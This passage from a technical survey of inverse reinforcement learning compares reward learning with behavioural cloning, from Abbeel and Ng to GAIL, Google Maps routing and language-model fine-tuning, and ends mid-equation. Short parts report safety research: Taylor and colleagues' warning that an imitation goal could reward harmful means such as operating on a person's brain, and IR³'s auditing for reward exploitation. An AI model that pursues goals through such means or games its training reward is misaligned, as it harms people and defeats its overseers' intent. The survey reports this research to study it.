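Cloning with log loss is a special case of this form of IRL. Take any policy p and give each action the reward β ln p(a|s). If future values are zero, then Q(s,a) = β ln p(a|s), and V(s) = β ln Σ p(a|s) = β ln 1 = 0. So the values are zero in every state, as assumed, and the softmax policy is p. Searching through these rewards is therefore equivalent to searching through policies, as cloning does.

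In practice, copying actions and learning a reward differ in how they can describe the expert. On a map of road and grass, two costs can explain a driver's choices in a million cells, while a direct description of the policy might need an entry for every cell. A driver who always turns right at junctions is easier to describe directly, because the policy is a single rule that no costs for road and grass can produce.

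The paper's main theorem gives the rate at which IRL learns from n recorded trips when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trips. If every move succeeds and some allowed reward explains the expert exactly, the error falls in proportion to d/n once n is large enough. Earlier guarantees for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth needed a hundred times as many recordings, compared with ten times as many under the new rate. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate in this setting.

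Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when a policy with d features fits the expert. So learning a reward does not in general take fewer demonstrations than cloning, even though an IRL learner knows the transition probabilities and a cloner doesn't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computing time aside, IRL is preferable when a few reward features explain the expert but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy is simple and no allowed reward leads to it.

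When moves have uncertain outcomes, this form of IRL can even need more demonstrations. Suppose wet grass made the expert's vehicle slide unusually often during the recordings. The slides raise the recorded grass total, so a learner that matches totals may infer that the expert likes grass more than they do. A learner that maximises the probability of the expert's actions avoids this error because it uses only the expert's choice in each cell. However, its optimisation problem can have false optima, while matching totals remains a convex problem. Nobody yet knows whether a single algorithm can make the best use of the data and run efficiently.

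IRL has a clearer advantage if the learner only has to perform well and need not reproduce the expert's distribution over trips. Let Δ be the largest error, over all allowed rewards, in the expert's value as estimated from the recordings. If the true reward is one of those allowed, then

expert's value − learner's value ≤ 2Δ + β × (the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies).

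With β = 0, this is a version of Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. The learner needs good estimates of the expert's feature totals but doesn't have to predict individual actions, so it avoids the exponential growth of errors that can affect cloning. A cloner can't do this because it has neither the reward's features nor a model of the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are all theorems, and the two researchers leave tests on practical problems to future work.

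### A reward that recognises the expert

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued on Arbital that Abbeel and Ng's method is imitation even though it uses a reward. He described the learned weights as a classifier for the human's behaviour, and the planning step as a search for behaviour that the classifier will wrongly label as the human's. Adversarial imitation, a later family of methods, uses neural networks in both roles.

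A learner that matches the expert's feature totals can't do better than the expert. It also copies every habit that affects those totals, such as the driver's circling on the grass, but not habits that don't, such as sounding the horn.

The argument applies less well to maximum-margin planning. When costs are positive, the planner never circles, even if the driver did, because circling only adds to the total cost. Its route can therefore be better than the demonstration. The driver's circling can still do harm in training, because each comparison with the circling driver lowers the cost of grass.

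Christiano was most interested in learners that can't do everything the human does. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier's features also include the score, but it may come to rely on the star alone. A learner trained to collect stars may then end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

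Abbeel and Ng's projection method partly avoids this problem. If the learner can reach any score but no stars, the mixture of policies nearest to the human's totals has the human's score and no stars. The failure comes from using the final reward by itself, because that reward is the difference between the human's totals and the mixture's. By then the totals differ only in stars, so the reward gives points no weight. If the learner loses points by trying to reach the star, the nearest mixture may also fall short of the human's score, depending on the units of the features.

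Christiano's remedy is for the human to change the demonstration. With a linear classifier, the human can read the weights, see that collecting stars identifies them as the human, and stop doing it. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game in which the learner and the human each try to pass for the other, but the human must always complete the task.

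This method can teach the learner only tasks that the human and the learner can both do in ways the classifier can't tell apart. If the human can only walk and the learner can only crawl, the method can't teach the learner to move, although both can move. The human also has to understand what the classifier responds to, which is harder when the classifier is more complex. Crusher's engineers had dealt with a similar mismatch between human and vehicle automatically, by converting each human route into the nearest manoeuvres that the vehicle's local planner could perform.

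Christiano accepts these limits for the sake of safety. Neither the learner nor the classifier pursues any result in the world beyond winning the game, so the human still makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

### People who don't maximise a reward

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered the goal "do what a trusted human would have done" for AI systems much more capable than those of the time. They thought it might be safer than an objective written by hand, which seemed impossibly difficult to get right. They were also wary of IRL because it relies on the "faulty assumption" that demonstrators are optimising a reward. They pointed out that people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral.

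This criticism matters most when someone treats the learned reward as a statement of what a person wants and has a powerful system maximise it. The system may then find plans that score highly because of errors in the reward. Maximum-margin planning doesn't assume that the driver has a reward, so the criticism matters less there, as long as the robot plans only ordinary routes on maps like those in training. Theorists have since studied what can be inferred from the behaviour of irrational experts.

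Imitating people also has problems. A system that perfectly imitates an incompetent driver will drive incompetently, which is why Taylor and colleagues specify a *trusted* human with time to think. They also note that a badly formulated goal of this kind could reward harmful ways of finding out what the person would have done, such as operating on the person's brain. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. If a classifier judges the imitation, the system is limited by what the classifier can detect. For example, a classifier that can assess grammar but not content would train the system to give grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct.

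### What a reward adds

For a single, unchanging task, the case for learning a reward is fairly weak. Cloning can need no more demonstrations than reward learning, and it doesn't require a model of the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that a cloned policy can run as a compact neural network with fixed memory use and response time, while a planner may take much longer on a large map.

A learned reward becomes more useful when the task changes. A planner can apply the learned costs to new maps, where a cloned policy may run into a dead end. It can also apply them to new destinations, as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi experiment. A cloned policy can take the destination as an input, but its training data must then show how the right action depends on the destination.

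Changes in the dynamics are a harder test. Suppose an expert can follow a ledge for three moves or take a detour of eight, with a penalty of 1 per move. On dry ground, the expert takes the ledge. On ice, each move along the ledge has a 10 per cent chance of sliding through a ditch, which adds a penalty of 50 but no extra moves. The average penalty for the ledge is now 3 + 0.3 × 50 = 18, while the detour's is still 8. A cloned policy trained on dry ground continues to use the ledge, while a planner with the right reward switches to the detour.

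But the planner switches only if the learned cost of the ditch is above 16.7, and the dry demonstrations may not establish that. If the only other route was a short cut through two ditch cells, the expert's choice of the ledge implies a ditch cost of at least 1.5 per cell. A learned cost of 2 is therefore consistent with every demonstration, but a planner using it would still send the vehicle along the icy ledge, as the cloned policy does.

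## 2016 to 2026: neural-network rewards, road networks and language models

Maximum-margin planning and maximum-entropy IRL both solve a planning problem every time the reward changes. On a map, Dijkstra's algorithm or value iteration can do this quickly. But a learner that controls a simulated humanoid without knowing its equations of motion can find good behaviour only by trial and error, and a full run of reinforcement learning after every change in the reward would take far too long. In 2016, two groups replaced the planner with a policy that improves a little whenever the reward changes.

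### Sampling in place of planning

Ziebart and colleagues' method computes Z, the sum of e^reward over all paths, with a pass over every state. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced, estimates Z from a sample of paths instead. A neural network can now supply the total cost c(ζ) of a path ζ, which is the negative of its reward. The learner draws paths from a policy that picks each one with a known probability q(ζ), and averages e^(−c(ζ))/q(ζ). Dividing by q corrects for the policy picking some paths more often than others.

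On the road-and-grass map with costs of 0.1 and 0.4, routes A, B and C cost 0.6, 1.6 and 1.1, so Z is 1.08. If the policy picks each route a third of the time, a single draw of A, B or C gives an estimate of 1.65, 0.61 or 1.00 respectively. If it picks them with the maximum-entropy model's own probabilities, every draw gives Z exactly. The best policy for estimating Z is therefore the one the current costs predict for the expert.

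Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, write the algorithm as two alternating steps:

- Cost step: change c to reduce E_expert[c(ζ)] + ln E_q[e^(−c(ζ)) / q(ζ)].
- Policy step: change q to reduce E_q[c(ζ)] + E_q[ln q(ζ)].

The cost step makes the demonstrations more probable. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, starting from the previous policy. If the policy rarely takes some low-cost path, the estimate of Z can be far off, so the algorithm adds the expert's demonstrations to the sample.

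### A policy against a discriminator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network generates images and another, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is real or generated. The two train against each other. Ho and Ermon applied this idea to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Let D(s,a) be the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability, which changes only the notation.) Training looks for

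min over π, max over D of E_expert[ln D(s,a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy of the policy and λ sets its weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust D to separate these from the expert's.
3. Take one reinforcement learning step with the reward −ln(1 − D(s,a)), which is high where the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's.

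For a fixed policy, the best discriminator D is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and learner's occupancy measures. With this D, the first two terms of the objective measure how far apart the occupancy measures are. GAIL therefore matches whole occupancy measures, while Abbeel and Ng matched only feature totals.

Ho and Ermon also proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning always amounts to a matching problem of this kind. The regulariser on the costs determines how the mismatch is measured. Limiting the costs to weighted sums of features gives either Abbeel and Ng's method or Syed and Schapire's 2007 game. Without a regulariser, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching is no use with only a few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state missing from them.

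On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's score. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60 per cent. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulated interaction, about as much as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

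### Why GAIL leaves no reward

Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator D is 1/2 everywhere, so the reward is 0.69 for every action in every state. Ng and Russell had listed constant rewards among the trivial answers. Earlier in training, the reward reflects only the remaining differences between the learner and the expert, as the weights did in Abbeel and Ng's projection method. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accordingly classify GAIL as imitation and guided cost learning as IRL.

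Finn and colleagues showed that a GAN can keep its reward if the discriminator has a special form:

D(ζ) = p(ζ) / (p(ζ) + q(ζ)), with p(ζ) = e^(−c(ζ)) / Z.

The policy's own probabilities q are known, so the discriminator has to learn only c and Z. The policy then minimises the average of

ln(1 − D(ζ)) − ln D(ζ) = ln q(ζ) − ln p(ζ) = c(ζ) + ln q(ζ) + ln Z,

which is the policy step of guided cost learning plus a constant. Finn and colleagues also proved that the best Z for this discriminator is the sampled estimate, and that the discriminator then changes c in the same direction as the cost step. Guided cost learning is therefore a GAN. Here, too, D ends at 1/2, but only because p equals q, and c still records which paths the expert prefers.

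An *energy-based model* assigns each outcome an energy E and a probability e^(−E)/Z. Maximum-entropy IRL is an example, with cost as the energy, so the same kind of GAN can train other energy-based models. The link also suggests why a learned cost can work better than cloning when the policy is too simple. If an expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a cloned policy that can't represent both choices may spread its predictions across the middle and hit the tree. A flexible cost function can give both sides a low cost and the tree a high one, and a policy trained on it can learn to pass on just one side.

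### Separating the goal from the route

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented this GAN and found that it failed on three of four benchmark tasks, because judging whole paths gave the policy a poor training signal. Their own method, adversarial IRL, judges single actions:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)).

At the end of training, f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. An agent given this as its reward mostly learns to copy the expert. If the expert turned left at a junction because the goal lay that way, turning left still earns a high reward after a wall has blocked the left-hand road.

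Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h are a form of *potential shaping*, which uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing the optimal policy. They capture the part of the learned reward that only indicates which way to go, and the engineer keeps only g. If every move succeeds and the true reward depends only on the state, then under a mild condition on the dynamics, g is the true reward plus a constant.

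In the transfer tests, each method learned in one environment and then had to cope with a changed one. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Maze with a moved wall | Four-legged robot with two legs disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
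| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

These tests are old, but they still clearly show that a learned reward can transfer where a copied policy fails. However, on a running task with no changes, the state-only reward led to a score of only 892, against 1,840 for a reward that could also depend on actions. The unknown constant can also change the best policy when the task ends at a goal, as the mountain car showed.

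### Two hundred million road segments

Exact planning is still possible on roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied the older methods to roads on a much larger scale. Their network has about 200 million states, several hundred times as many as in the taxi experiment of 2008. Each state is a road segment, and the actions are the turns between segments. They trained on 110 million trips by people navigating with Google Maps and tested on 10 million more. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

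One table of rewards works for every destination, while a table of actions would need a separate entry for each combination of segment, turn and destination. Google can therefore compute the rewards in advance and use a fast search algorithm to find the route for each request.

The study's own algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), has a parameter H for the number of moves that the modelled driver chooses at random:

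1. Dijkstra's algorithm computes the reward of the best route to the destination from every segment.
2. H rounds of the maximum-entropy backward pass update these values and produce a random policy.
3. The modelled driver follows the random policy for H moves, then takes the best remaining route.

The method reduces to maximum-entropy IRL when H = ∞, to Bayesian IRL's softmax over single actions when H = 1, and to maximum-margin planning when H = 0 and a margin term is added to the reward.

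When H is 0, RHIP makes the same update to the reward as maximum-margin planning, provided that the planner adds the margin term to the reward of each move. At each segment of a recorded trip, RHIP compares the driver's next move, followed by the model's route from there, with the model's route from the segment itself. With H at 0, all the model's routes are best routes. The best route from the driver's second segment is added in the first comparison and subtracted in the next, so it cancels, as do the best routes from all later segments. Only the driver's whole route and the best route from the starting point remain, and the update is the difference between their feature totals.

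Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine cities and regions, including Cairo, Manila and Manchester. The table shows the percentage of car trips for which the planned route exactly matched the driver's. Each column represents one of four kinds of reward: a weighted sum of features, a neural network, a separate weight for every road segment, and the last two combined.

| Method | Weighted sum | Neural network | Weight per segment | Network and weights |
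| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum-margin planning | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of trips, and the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns matched 42.7 per cent. Maximum-margin planning came last among the learning methods with every kind of reward, and with a weighted sum it did no better than the hand-tuned penalties. The test used the single best route, which is what the margin method trains the planner to find, so a measure that favours probabilistic models can't explain the result. Barnes and colleagues say the method became less popular because it is not robust to noisy data, which is consistent with the taxi experiment.

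The choice of reward made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Giving every segment its own weight improved maximum-margin planning by 6.1 points and left it only 0.7 points behind maximum entropy. RHIP's lead over the next-best method was 0.2 points for cars (p = 0.051). Speed is a stronger argument for RHIP. With H = 10, it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. It also avoids an infinite Z, which caused sudden jumps in the maximum-entropy method's training loss.

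Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time. The model raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested only in some regions, the improvement was 24.1 per cent.

Weights for single road segments can account for factors that no feature records. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learner corrected for the error by giving that segment a large positive weight. But such a weight doesn't help on other roads, and regional models were less accurate when tested outside their own regions. Some of the recorded drivers were presumably following the app's suggestions, in which case their trips partly reflect Google's earlier planner rather than their own preferences.

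### Tokens as actions

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is always the text with that token added. A reference answer is an expert demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on reference answers, maximises the log-probability of each token in them, so it is behavioural cloning with log loss.

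*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the link between such cloning and IRL to extract a reward from a fine-tuned model. Under the maximum-entropy model without discounting, ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so

ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log-probability of each token is therefore a reward r plus potential shaping by the value function V. So a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token, but its log-probabilities alone aren't enough to separate r from V.

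*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes IRL as fine-tuning with the added condition that the policy must be optimal for some reward. It argues that IRL generalises better because cloning's errors grow with the square of the text's length. The 2024 result on log loss weakens that argument. The added condition also rules out no policy if the reward can be any function of the text, as the link with cloning implies. Any advantage must therefore come from restricting the reward or from training on the model's own answers.

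A planner can't search through all possible answers, so researchers use substitutes. For maximum entropy, they sample answers from the model, and the reward rises for the expert's answers and falls for the model's, as in guided cost learning. Another option is to compare each good answer with a single rival. If Δ is the good answer's lead in reward, the two losses are

- maximum margin: max(0, M − Δ)
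- maximum entropy: ln(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

For a lead of 0.5, the loss is 0.30 with a margin of M = 0.8 and 0.47 with τ = 1. For a lead of 2, the losses are 0 and 0.13. The margin M is the same for every pair, so this version lacks the growing margin of maximum-margin planning.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Fine-tuning a model that reasons before it answers is difficult in practice because the demonstrations usually contain only the answer, and the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by learning a reward for the answer and using reinforcement learning to find the reasoning.

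RARO is a relative of GAIL in which the same language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly, and the policy is rewarded when the critic picks wrongly. Both receive a partial reward for a tie, which keeps the training signal from turning into noise as the policy approaches the expert.

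The tests used small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and for poetry another language model, GPT-5, judged how often a poem was better than the expert's. All figures are percentages:

| Training method | Countdown (1.5 billion) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poetry (7 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
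| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Preferring expert answers to the model's own (DPO) | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward from the model's probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO did best among the methods that had no answer checker, and on Countdown it came close to the method that had one. Its critic was also useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. But the critic's judgement comes from a large neural network, so people can't read from it what the experts value.

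Other researchers want a reward for each step of the reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer such a reward from experts' written reasoning instead of training a model to copy that reasoning. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns step-by-step rewards from expert solutions alone.

### Rewards that people can read

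In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as program code, which an engineer can inspect and run. An evolutionary search improves the code until it fits the expert's behaviour. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) keeps the reward readable by basing it on only eight features of an answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and length. A simple discriminator learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's answers using these features. The reward is ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer is a demonstration.

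Despite the paper's title, the demonstrators were language models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, to train a model with 3 billion parameters. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Leaving out ties, supervised fine-tuning won 79.0 per cent of these comparisons. Further training with the learned reward raised this to 85.8 per cent, while DPO raised it to 82.0. Training that simply maximised the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8, so learning how the demonstrators balanced the features worked better in this case. On a different model, the plain scores did better, winning 75.9 per cent against 61.8 for the learned reward.

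In the runs above, the discriminator kept adjusting to the model's latest answers. Wiliński and colleagues also tried freezing it after the initial fit. The average answer then grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate fell from 85.8 to 58.1 per cent. The frozen discriminator scored the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. The experts' answers had been longer than the original model's, so the discriminator's weights rewarded length without limit. Without length among the features, freezing barely changed the win rate (83.7 against 84.6 per cent). A reward that only has to separate the expert from the current learner can be badly wrong about behaviour that neither has shown.

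### Inferring what a trained model was rewarded for

IRL can also treat a finished language model as the expert. Companies usually train these models with a reward based on human preferences, and an auditor might want to know what a model learned from it. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs such a reward as a separate network and searches that network for features that encourage the model to exploit its training objective.

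Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested whether they could recover a reward they already knew. They trained small language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an answer from the trained model with one from the original model and assumed that the trained model's answer was better. They then tried to recover the classifier's scores from these pairs.

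Failure-aware IRL concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly equally. It adds a correction to the reward for these pairs and requires a larger margin on them or, in the maximum-entropy version, uses a lower τ. It can identify failures from the learned reward's small margins or from true toxicity labels. The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. AUC is the chance that the reward ranks a random better answer above a random worse one. The last column measures the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences of scale and offset.

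| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but the paper's table shows that the two rewards learned this way were the furthest from it. One of them still ranked answers best, so an auditor who checked only the rankings would have picked a less faithful reward. Using true labels improved both the distance and the rankings, but an auditor of someone else's model won't normally have them.

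The rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues retrained an original model with a failure-aware reward, about 6 per cent of its output was toxic, compared with 9 per cent for a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the larger margins shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and conclude that their method reduces ambiguity. The theorem is correct but does little to identify the right reward. Any reward that meets the ordinary margins will also meet the larger ones if multiplied by a big enough number, so the stricter conditions rule out small rewards but not any ranking of the answers.

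## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal: results from 1999 to 2026

Some errors in the learned rewards came from a shortage of data, such as a lack of recordings on icy ground. But even an observer who knew the exact probability of every action the expert might take in every state, along with all the transition probabilities, would not know everything about the reward. The remaining uncertainty would depend on how the expert turns rewards into actions.

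### Changes that cancel out

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Engineers often add bonuses to help an agent learn, but these can backfire. An agent that earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away can collect points for ever by going back and forth.

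Potential shaping, which adversarial IRL also uses, avoids this. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number. Then add to the reward of every move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term cancels except the first potential, which depends only on the starting state. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In tasks without discounting, the additions around any closed loop sum to zero, so an agent gains no extra reward from them by going in circles (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

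For example, a vehicle can reach its goal through one road cell or one grass cell, and γ is 0.9. The potential is −10 on the road, 10 on the grass, and 0 at the start and the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start to road | −1 | −10 |
| Road to goal | 0 | 10 |
| Start to grass | −3 | 6 |
| Grass to goal | 0 | −10 |

The road route still has a higher total under the shaped reward (−10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1) than the grass route (6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3), even though that reward seems to describe a driver who likes grass and dislikes roads.

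Adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But if a task can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state, or the last term doesn't cancel. This is why the constant mattered for the mountain car.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy whatever the dynamics are. An observer who knows the dynamics faces more ambiguity about the reward, because other changes can also preserve the best policy in that one environment.

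For potential shaping to be safe, the reward must also be attached to the state where a move ends. Many IRL methods attach it to the action instead, so their rewards include the average potential of the places where the action led under the old dynamics. Suppose the left turn used to lead onto the grass, but a new ramp now takes the vehicle from the turn straight to the goal. The turn is as rough as before, so its original reward is still −3 and the road is still better. A learner that has attached the shaped reward of 6 to turning left now prefers the ramp, because it no longer receives the −10 that used to follow.

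### An optimal expert and a softmax expert

The *feasible set* contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour under a given model of how the expert acts. If the expert is optimal, the reward must give the expert's occupancy measure at least as high a total as any other occupancy measure. Each comparison restricts the rewards to one side of a plane through zero, and the rewards that satisfy every comparison form a cone. Multiplying a reward in the cone by a positive number, or adding two rewards in the cone, gives another reward in the cone.

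One can build every member of the cone for an expert with a single best action in each state. Choose any value v(s) for every state, and any positive gap for every action that the expert rejects. Then set

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) − gap(s,a),

with a gap of zero for the expert's own action. On a grid of 25 cells with four moves, there are 100 rewards to find, and this recipe has 25 free values and 75 free gaps. Perfect knowledge of the policy yields inequalities between the rewards but doesn't fix a single number.

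A softmax expert reveals far more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the expert of causal-entropy IRL, for whom ln π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β, where β is the weight on randomness. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) + β ln π(a|s).

The construction is the same, but the gap is now −β ln π(a|s), which the observer can measure. Cao and colleagues prove that for each choice of v, exactly one reward explains the policy, and v is the expert's value function under that reward. On the 25-cell grid, the action probabilities give 75 independent numbers, which leaves the reward with 25 degrees of freedom, all of them due to potential shaping.

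The observer therefore knows how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of the advantage comes immediately. The observer also needs to know β. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that behaviour doesn't separate the scale of the reward from the expert's randomness, so they set β to 1 by convention. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the expert's behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for situations that the expert encounters with probability zero.

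### Whether the ambiguity matters

Some questions have an answer even though demonstrations don't determine the reward. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between two policies' values. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with ln π(a|s) in place of the reward. For example, an analyst could estimate how much a doctor would lose, by the doctor's own standards, if they followed a proposed treatment rule with the same kind of patients.

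Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave a general test of whether a data source reveals enough about a reward for a given use. They treat the source as a function that takes a reward and returns the data an observer would see with unlimited recordings. They treat the use, such as computing a policy, as another function of the reward. An observer cannot distinguish two rewards that produce the same data, so the source is good enough if any two such rewards also give the same result in that use.

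By the same comparison, data source A is at least as informative as data source B if A can separate every pair of rewards that B can. The table gives the main results for a fixed environment. In the noisy comparisons, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one with a softmax probability, so mistakes are most common when the total rewards are close.

| Data | What remains unknown |
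| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Policy of a softmax expert | Shaping, and how a move's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| All optimal actions in every state | The above, and the size of every gap |
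| Trips by an optimal expert | The above, and almost everything about states the expert doesn't visit |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. A judge who always picks the better of two trips shows only their order, while one who picks it 60 per cent of the time also shows that they are close in value. This advantage depends on the error rate varying with the gap in value exactly as assumed, and on the judge seeing each pair many times.

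The ambiguity of nearly all these sources is harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. A ranking of three trips, for example, isn't enough to determine whether a planner should choose the middle one or an even chance of the best or the worst.

Applying a reward in an environment with different dynamics requires knowing much more about it. Suppose a vehicle on wet grass slides one time in ten, and the average reward for the move is −3.9. A reward of −3 for a clean move and −12 for a slide gives that average, but so does a reward of −3.9 for both. If the chance of sliding rises to one half, the first reward averages −7.5 and the second still averages −3.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any move whose dynamics have changed and any average one chooses, some reward fits the old data perfectly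 and gives that average in the new environment. The theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend only on the state and action, and not on where the move ends, although shaping can still make those unreliable in a new environment.

Economists routinely have to predict behaviour under conditions that their data don't cover. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been among the world's highest for so long that past data couldn't show what a cut would do. The economists estimated consumers' preferences and then computed how people would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. They found that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. A reward that only reproduces behaviour under the old tax isn't enough for such a forecast.

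### Watching the expert in two environments

Shaping confounds present and future rewards, but observing behaviour under a different discount factor can separate them. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left, for a reward of x now and y one step later, or turn right for nothing. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the driver turns left 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds of turning left are then 2, so x + 0.9y = 2, which many pairs of x and y satisfy. A less patient driver with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 turns left 77 per cent of the time, so x + 0.5y = 1.2. Solving the two equations gives x = 0.2 and y = 2.

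Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two softmax experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. The reward is determined up to a constant if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) u(s′) for all s and a

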